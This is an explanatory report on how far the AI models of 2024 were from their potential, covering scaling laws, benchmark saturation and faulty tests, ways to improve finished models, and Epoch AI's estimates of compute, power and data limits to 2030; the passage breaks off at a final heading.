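# How far the AI models of 2024 were from their potential, and how forecasters judge the speed of progress

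## What "potential" and "speed of progress" mean for an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models have been the main line of development in artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s, and companies have trained each generation with more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) than the last. By 2024, some observers thought the method was close to exhausted, while others thought that most of what it could achieve, or even most of what existing models could already do, was still unused.

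Both camps spoke of AI's "potential" and cited measurements of its speed of progress, but they often meant different things by these terms. A model can be near one limit and far from another, and the same test results can look like an acceleration or a plateau depending on the scale used.

### Four ceilings

In the narrowest sense, an AI model's potential is the best performance anyone can get from it after training ends. Its internal numbers are then fixed, but the quality of its work still depends on how users phrase a request, which tools they connect, and whether they let it try several times and keep the best answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of these techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

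A higher ceiling is what the same training method would produce with more compute and data. Nobody has built such models yet, so researchers can only estimate this ceiling. They usually do this by extending a curve through the models that exist.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. A model that gets every task right has reached the maximum score and cannot improve on that benchmark, even if it still cannot do other tasks.

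The last ceiling is physical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists limits that include the speed of light, Landauer's principle (erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy), Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. These limits are well understood, but according to the report they do not easily settle whether a particular ability is possible. The distance to the limits can be roughly calculated for chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that calculations per unit of energy could increase by a factor of about 100 within the present way of making chips, and by a factor of about a million if the technology came close to Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids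 erasing information, could go further.

Evidence about one of these ceilings is weak evidence about the others. For example, if scores bunch near the top of a benchmark, it doesn't follow that the training method has reached its limit.

### How training works, and the floor under the loss

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. The developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Post-training comes next and covers everything else that makes the model more useful, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes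 the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model predicted every token correctly and with certainty. No model can reach zero on real text, because what a person has written so far never fully determines what they will write next.

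Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for a finite amount of training data. The constants A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the entropy of natural text, which is the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,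 a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The same team built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the true token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, and the floor corresponds to about 18%. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute. That would reduce the excess over the floor from 0.25 to about 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would reduce it to about 0.06. The formula therefore implies diminishing returns, so shrinking gains in loss from successively larger models do not by themselves show that it has failed.

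Estimates of how far a given model is from the floor are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit puts Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 (depending on rounding) on the old one. The recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found discrepancies of up to 15.2% between possible readings of the reported model sizes, but none of them meaningfully changed the ratio.

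Extrapolation greatly increases the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and found versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. They then extended them to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between versions by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best possible fit, but better fitting would not eliminate it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. A 2024 claim that the method had one or two orders of magnitude of useful scaling left was well within this range of uncertainty.

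E is the lower limit on prediction error for text, but it doesn't show what a model at that limit could do. Loss and ability are related, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that average error across a set of tasks follows an exponential curve in the loss. But the formula containing E covers only pretraining, and improvements have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. The formula also doesn't limit what other training methods could achieve, although *Fast and Simplex* (2025) notes that most proposed changes to model design have shifted the formula's curve without much changing its exponents.

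### Saturation, and why the top may lie below 100%

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the leading models' scores be so close that measurement noise could explain the differences, and that they be near the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are close together but not near that limit, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. It infers the highest possible score from the best one recorded, since 100% is unreachable on many benchmarks.

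To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best model and the fifth-best by the standard error of that gap to get R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. Benchmarks with more test items tended to score lower. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 did so. The count of 29 needs some caution because the index mixes saturation with stagnation. It gives the same value to five models bunched at 95% and five bunched at 40% if the bunching is equally tight relative to the noise. The index also depends on how strongly the size of the test set enters the noise estimate. When Akhtar and colleagues gave size full weight, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same score band, although the ranking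 changed little.

When the highest score a model can reach on a test is below 100%, the cause is usually faults in the test itself. If 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. The most thoroughly examined case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. In each problem, the model must fix a real bug in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. Three software engineers had independently vetted every problem. Even so, progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months.

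*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. For example, one test imported a function by a name that does not appear in the problem description, so valid solutions failed immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

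OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those problems. About 82 were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those legitimately, the maximum score would be about 84%, three points above the best score when the audit was published.

Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for some tasks, which implies that these had been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning used details from the release notes of a later version of the software. Faulty tests held scores down and memorised answers pushed them up, so neither the slow rise nor the level of 80.9% reliably measures programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended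 another, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too.

### How the choice of scale changes the speed

Even a faultless benchmark can give a misleading impression of speed, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Statisticians often convert percentages into logits. The logit of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), so 50% is zero logits and each added logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a series of models started at 50% and gained exactly one logit a year, its score would rise by about 23 percentage points in the first year, to 73%, but by only about 7 points in the third, from 88% to 95%.

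| Year | Ability (logits) | Score | Points gained in the year | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 8% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 56% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 60% |

Progress measured by the score accelerates until the middle of the period and then appears to approach a plateau. Measured by the share of remaining failures eliminated each year, progress speeds up every year. In logits, the rate of improvement is constant. All three readings describe the same models and none is an error, so a claim of acceleration means little until one names the measure on which the rate of improvement has risen. The same is true of a claim that progress has reached a plateau, meaning a lasting fall of that rate to near zero.

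The highest achievable score matters as much as the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the step from 74.9% to 80.9% is about 0.35 logits if the maximum is 100%. If the maximum is 84%, rescaling the scores to it makes the same step about 1.2 logits, more than three times as much. That calculation assumes that models passed only sound problems, which the memorised answers make doubtful, but it shows how much an apparent slowdown can depend on an assumption about the test.

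Four shapes of growth recur in these arguments. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, and the doubling time gets shorter. Its extreme form, hyperbolic growth, would in theory reach infinity at a finite date, but Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow it well before then in any finite system. A sigmoid, or S-curve, speeds up at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

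The scores in the table follow a sigmoid, which forecasters find hard to recognise in time because it starts out much like an exponential. The score more than doubles at each step from 5% to 12% to 27%, and those three numbers would look about the same if the ceiling were far higher.

Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on how ability scales with compute, as well as on how fast compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They estimate growth of about tenfold a year for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold growth yields one step a year and progress is linear. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute,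 progress is exponential. They leave open which of these relationships holds, or whether the true one is in between.

The output is also hard to measure over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a harder test replaces each saturated one and its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so there is no single trend to extend. Researchers have tried to solve this by combining many benchmarks into one score, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or by measuring a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

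### Where the best models stood in early 2024

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was still among the strongest models at the start of 2024. A later study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the first version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes on tasks drawn mostly from software work. According to Second Thoughts, the same study gave estimates of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Newer models have long since passed 50 minutes. Nearly all of the gain in minutes between 2019 and 2025 came after GPT-4, although the horizon grew by a little more than threefold a year both before and after its release.

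These figures show how the models performed when METR ran them, and someone else might have got better results from the same models. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues judged that most of the techniques they surveyed improved a finished model's benchmark results more than using five times as much training compute would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.

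## 2023 to mid-2024: abilities left unused in finished models

Throughout 2023, researchers kept publishing techniques that raised the scores of models whose training had already ended. If more such techniques follow, a model's results at release are only a lower bound on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues argued this about the leading models of the time, writing that GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2 might later become significantly more capable in certain areas with only minor changes. They also noted that large models often gain more from the techniques than small ones, so further techniques could become usable as models grow. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called gains of this sort "unhobbling".

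### Five ways to improve a finished model

Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text given to the model, for instance by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits up a task, passes work between copies of the model and stores notes. Solution choice means generating many candidate answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training. The table gives one example of each.

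| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
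| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has the model test its code, review failures and search for better attempts | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

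The 10% in the last row is the most one-time compute that any technique in the survey needed. These figures leave out human labour. One technique needed about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning for it. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work.

### Converting scores into compute

A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the estimated training compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach the improved score without the technique, divided by the training compute of the improved model. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

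The figure of 26 for solution choice comes from a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A model generated 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and the team fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. At about 200 tokens per solution, the verifier was trained on about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. For each new problem, the model generated 100 solutions and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method beat one with 175 billion that gave a single answer. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute differs by the same factor as their size. Davidson and colleagues put this factor at 26, although 175 divided by 6 is about 29.

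The small model needed far less training than the large one, but it took more compute to use. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the compute of writing one, so each problem took about seven times as much compute as a single answer from the large model.

Davidson and colleagues sometimes extended a trend when no suitable pair of models existed. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and they assumed that it had used ten times the training compute. LATS scored 71, which was 39 points more than an earlier scaffolding program. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The researchers call this estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points. The same approach produced a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics model, and they consider some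 of the values from that calculation implausibly high. A gain can be huge simply because extra training hardly improves scores on the test.

Davidson and colleagues' estimates for chain of thought depend heavily on which models they compared. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM family, whose largest member was easy to beat because it had trained on too little data for its size. When they repeated the calculation with another family of models and mostly less mathematical tests, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. The survey also used data from only one paper for each technique, and inventors tend to report the tests on which their technique does well. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures but consider them informative in aggregate.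 However, the second calculation for chain of thought suggests that the typical gain of 5 to 20 may be too high for work outside mathematics.

### Repeated attempts

A simpler way to use extra compute is to give a model the same problem many times. If it has a 1% chance of solving the problem on any one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, or 92% for 250 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works in practice, using "coverage" to mean the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

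On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs like those in SWE-bench Verified, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Repeated attempts with a cheaper model could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

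Brown and colleagues used up to 10,000 attempts on other tasks, and coverage usually kept rising. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. Many results fit the formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. However, more attempts do not help a model that lacks the ability. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained less code.

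High coverage can also include lucky guesses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tiny Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%, but MATH answers are graded only on their final result. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by hand and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Those answers came from a much larger model on the easier GSM8K problems, so the check is weak evidence about Pythia's 57%.

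The bigger difficulty is picking the right answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per MATH problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to select one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers. The share answered correctly with the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts loses to a more common wrong one.

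Programming only partly avoids this problem. Tests can check each attempt, but a programmer with a new bug rarely has tests that already recognise the correct fix. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests that defined success also identified the successful attempts. For 11.3% of the problems, these tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution, although leaving those problems out changed the overall result little. The 56% is therefore best read as the share of bugs for which the model could produce a passing fix, and someone without the benchmark's tests would solve a smaller share.

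### More compute for each answer

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, studied problems that have no answer key available when the model is used. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and let it generate up to 256 answers to each. In one method, a verifier scored every step of a solution, so a search could drop weak partial solutions early. In the other, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. Prompting alone had not produced useful revisions, so they fine-tuned the model to revise. About 38% of correct answers still became wrong in the next revision, so a verifier or majority vote had to choose among the versions.

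The researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best strategy for each level. When the model revised its answers, this let 64 answers do better than 256 independent ones from which a verifier picked the best. When it used search, 16 answers nearly matched 64 independent ones. These comparisons don't count the considerable compute needed to measure difficulty. On the two easiest levels, more searching made the results worse, apparently because it found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

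Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The larger model takes 14 times as much compute to train and to run. A developer who keeps the small model can use the saved compute on its answers, so each answer can use 14 + 39/R times as much compute as before, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was pretrained on. The factor is about 258 when R is 0.16 but only about 16 when R is 22, because heavy use spreads the saved training compute over many more answers. The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems when R was low, while the larger one tended to do better on hard problems or under heavy use. In these experiments, the small model's unused ability was mainly on problems it could already solve some of the time.

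Later work found larger effects on some tests. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given extra compute and a well-chosen strategy for using it, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The best strategy depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared eight open models on four reasoning datasets and also found no strategy that was best everywhere. But for a given type of model, the best achievable result kept rising with the compute budget.

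### Combining techniques and moving beyond the tests

Davidson and colleagues doubt that the gains from different techniques multiply, and they expect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task. If the gains did multiply, a gain of 20 from tool use, 9 from chain of thought and 26 from a verifier would together be worth 4,680 times the original training compute. The researchers' highest estimates did come from combinations, such as a gain of over 220 for web browsing together with picking the best of several answers, but they have little confidence in those figures.

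One of the few step-by-step records of how added techniques change a model's score comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming. DeepMind added six techniques, one after another, to a model with about 1 billion parameters that generated 1,000 candidate solutions per problem. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions slightly lowered the score, and the fourth and fifth account for practically all of the improvement.

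This uncertainty makes future gains hard to forecast. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly post-training techniques improve. They wanted the estimate for assessing models that are openly released or stolen, since others can keep adding new techniques to them. They produced only very rough rates of improvement and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They say that their work contains a good deal of guesswork they could not always justify, and that how well different techniques combine remains a major unknown. They recommend experiments on tasks directly related to dangerous abilities, because a compute-equivalent gain averaged over many tasks may not predict those abilities.

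Gains on one test often fail to appear on another. Toolformer did not translate significantly better even though it could call a translation system. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it did so, but no gain on many other language tests. A verifier trained on mathematics helps only with mathematics, although developers could train similar ones for other subjects. Chain of thought, majority voting and agent programs apply more widely. Brown and colleagues and Snell and colleagues used only tasks with right or wrong answers, so their results are weak evidence about unused ability in tasks such as writing an essay or advising a client.

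### Whether post-training reveals ability or creates it

If post-training only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, pretraining sets the limit on what anyone can get from the model, but that limit is higher and harder to estimate if post-training can add new abilities.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an early 2025 essay from Interconnects, takes the first view. Its author's team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the model's pretraining unchanged. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can also produce better results than fine-tuning on millions of worked examples, which the essay treats as a sign that the ability was already there. The essay acknowledges other research in which post-training taught models new skills, but it says it is hard to tell whether a skill is entirely new or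 had already appeared in pretraining.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them repeated attempts at problems with automatically checkable answers. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the first-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, and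 that they lost some rare ones.

Yue and colleagues also measured how much ability remained unused after training. Across six reinforcement learning methods, the trained model's first-attempt score was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the original model's score with 256 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, so they looked at 25 hard GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On harder competition problems, they found a sound solution in five of the six clear cases, a very small sample.

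Their evidence has other limits. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, not o1 or o3, the reasoning models OpenAI introduced from late 2024. To show that the original model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning, they analysed 16 answers to each of only two problems. They also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond the original's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is possible if the training tasks follow a planned order, called a curriculum.

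There is firmer evidence that a model can acquire new abilities from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It solved more problems than its original version, no matter how many attempts each was given. Training of this kind, called distillation, cannot improve the best existing models, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

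Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a user with a reliable checker can find the correct solution. A user without a checker gains little until further training enables the model to solve the problem on the first attempt. For that user, the training has created a useful ability, even if the model could already produce every step of the solution.

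## 2024 to 2025: estimates of the room above the models of the day

Better prompts, tools and repeated attempts can only build on what a model has already learned. The larger claims in 2024 about AI's potential were about models that nobody had trained yet. They depended on how much bigger training runs could become and how much more developers could get out of each unit of compute.

### Four constraints on a larger training run

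By 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examines whether that pace could last until 2030. It estimates the largest training run that would be feasible by then under each of four constraints: electricity, chip supply, training data, and latency (delays inside the computers that extra hardware does not remove). For comparison, training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

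| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

The researchers concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short before chips did. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about 6.6 years (log 10,000 / log 4). Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would be reached in late 2029.

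The ranges are wide, but the width matters less because growth is so fast. The upper figure for power across many sites is 100 times the lower one, a gap that fourfold growth a year would cover in 3.3 years. Even the lower figure would let the trend continue until early 2028.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as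 Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is close to the 6.8-gigawatt capacity of Grand Coulee, the largest power plant in the United States.

Epoch AI expected a single site to have only 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, so a developer might have to spread the training run over several sites. It projected that US data centres would have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, and that other kinds of computing would use 60 of them. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Developers could also pay for new power plants, and Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. The grid is harder to expand, because new transmission lines take about ten years and new US power plants were waiting around five years for a connection.

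The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or equivalent chips. If one developer could get a fifth of the supply, the world would have to produce about 100 million. Epoch AI's median projection was well above that, with enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The bottlenecks were packaging, which joins processors to fast memory, and production of the memory itself. Making the processors was less of a problem, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, their Taiwanese manufacturer.

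A training run takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, this equals 0.3 × D², so compute rises with the square of the data. The indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. Training on all of it once at that ratio would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of 2 × 10^29.

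Images and video could make up the difference. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. It estimated that each image or second equals 22 tokens, which would add some 400 trillion tokens, but it considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible. The researchers also questioned how much pictures would improve a model's reasoning. They left out synthetic data, or AI-generated text, because the evidence on it was mixed. They roughly calculated that generating good synthetic data for a training run would take about as much compute as the run itself.

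Latency is a more distant constraint, which would become a problem only for runs at least 15 times larger than 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A training program processes text in batches and updates the model after each one. Every batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, which takes a minimum amount of time, and a larger model has more layers and needs more batches. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the update.

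Epoch AI asked what was technically feasible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. The computers for such a training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### When human text might run out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) originally forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2026. They then moved the forecast to a later date, partly because developers had learned to train on the same text several times (Fortune, 2024). In the revised version, they expected models to use the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

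One estimate of the text on the indexed web uses the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the number of pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

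Two adjustments to the estimated stock of text largely cancel out. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but training on it repeatedly is worth as much as having three to five times more text. An earlier experiment had put the maximum at 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues thought reaching it would take an impractical number of passes. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?*, the usable stock after both adjustments is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

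The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years, which gives the study's median date of 2028. A stock three times as large would delay the date by only about 15 months, so the forecast depends more on continued growth than on the size of the web. Developers also train models on more text than is recommended for their size, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, and this can make the date earlier.

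The forecast date has not moved much since. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still expected high-quality text to run out later in the decade, but they thought this might slow progress without stopping it. By then, post-training on generated tasks and carefully selected data had begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. A shortage of human text limits this training less because a program can generate new tasks and check the answers, which works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming. But training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse.

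### Aschenbrenner's sum

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner added up the improvements in AI models from compute, algorithms and what he called unhobbling. He counted in orders of magnitude so that he could add factors that multiply each other. Physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold, and better algorithms contributed about another half. Together they increased effective compute about tenfold a year.

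Unhobbling covers changes that let a model use the ability it already has, and it is harder to convert into an equivalent amount of compute. Aschenbrenner expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could use a computer and carry out long projects. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student, and predicted another step of that size by 2027. He thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

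In *AI scaling myths*, published the same month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a scaling law predicts only how the loss will fall. Users care about what a model can do, and no comparable law predicts which new abilities will come with a lower loss. Models could therefore disappoint even if compute kept growing on trend.

The objection applies to the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. Average error on existing tasks tends to fall along with the loss, but the average is little help in predicting whether a model will acquire a particular ability it lacks. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still gave the link between scale and capability as the main uncertainty about further scaling. They also mention evidence that some new abilities appear sudden only because of the way people score them. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of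 a task right, raising its reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

### Compute since 2024

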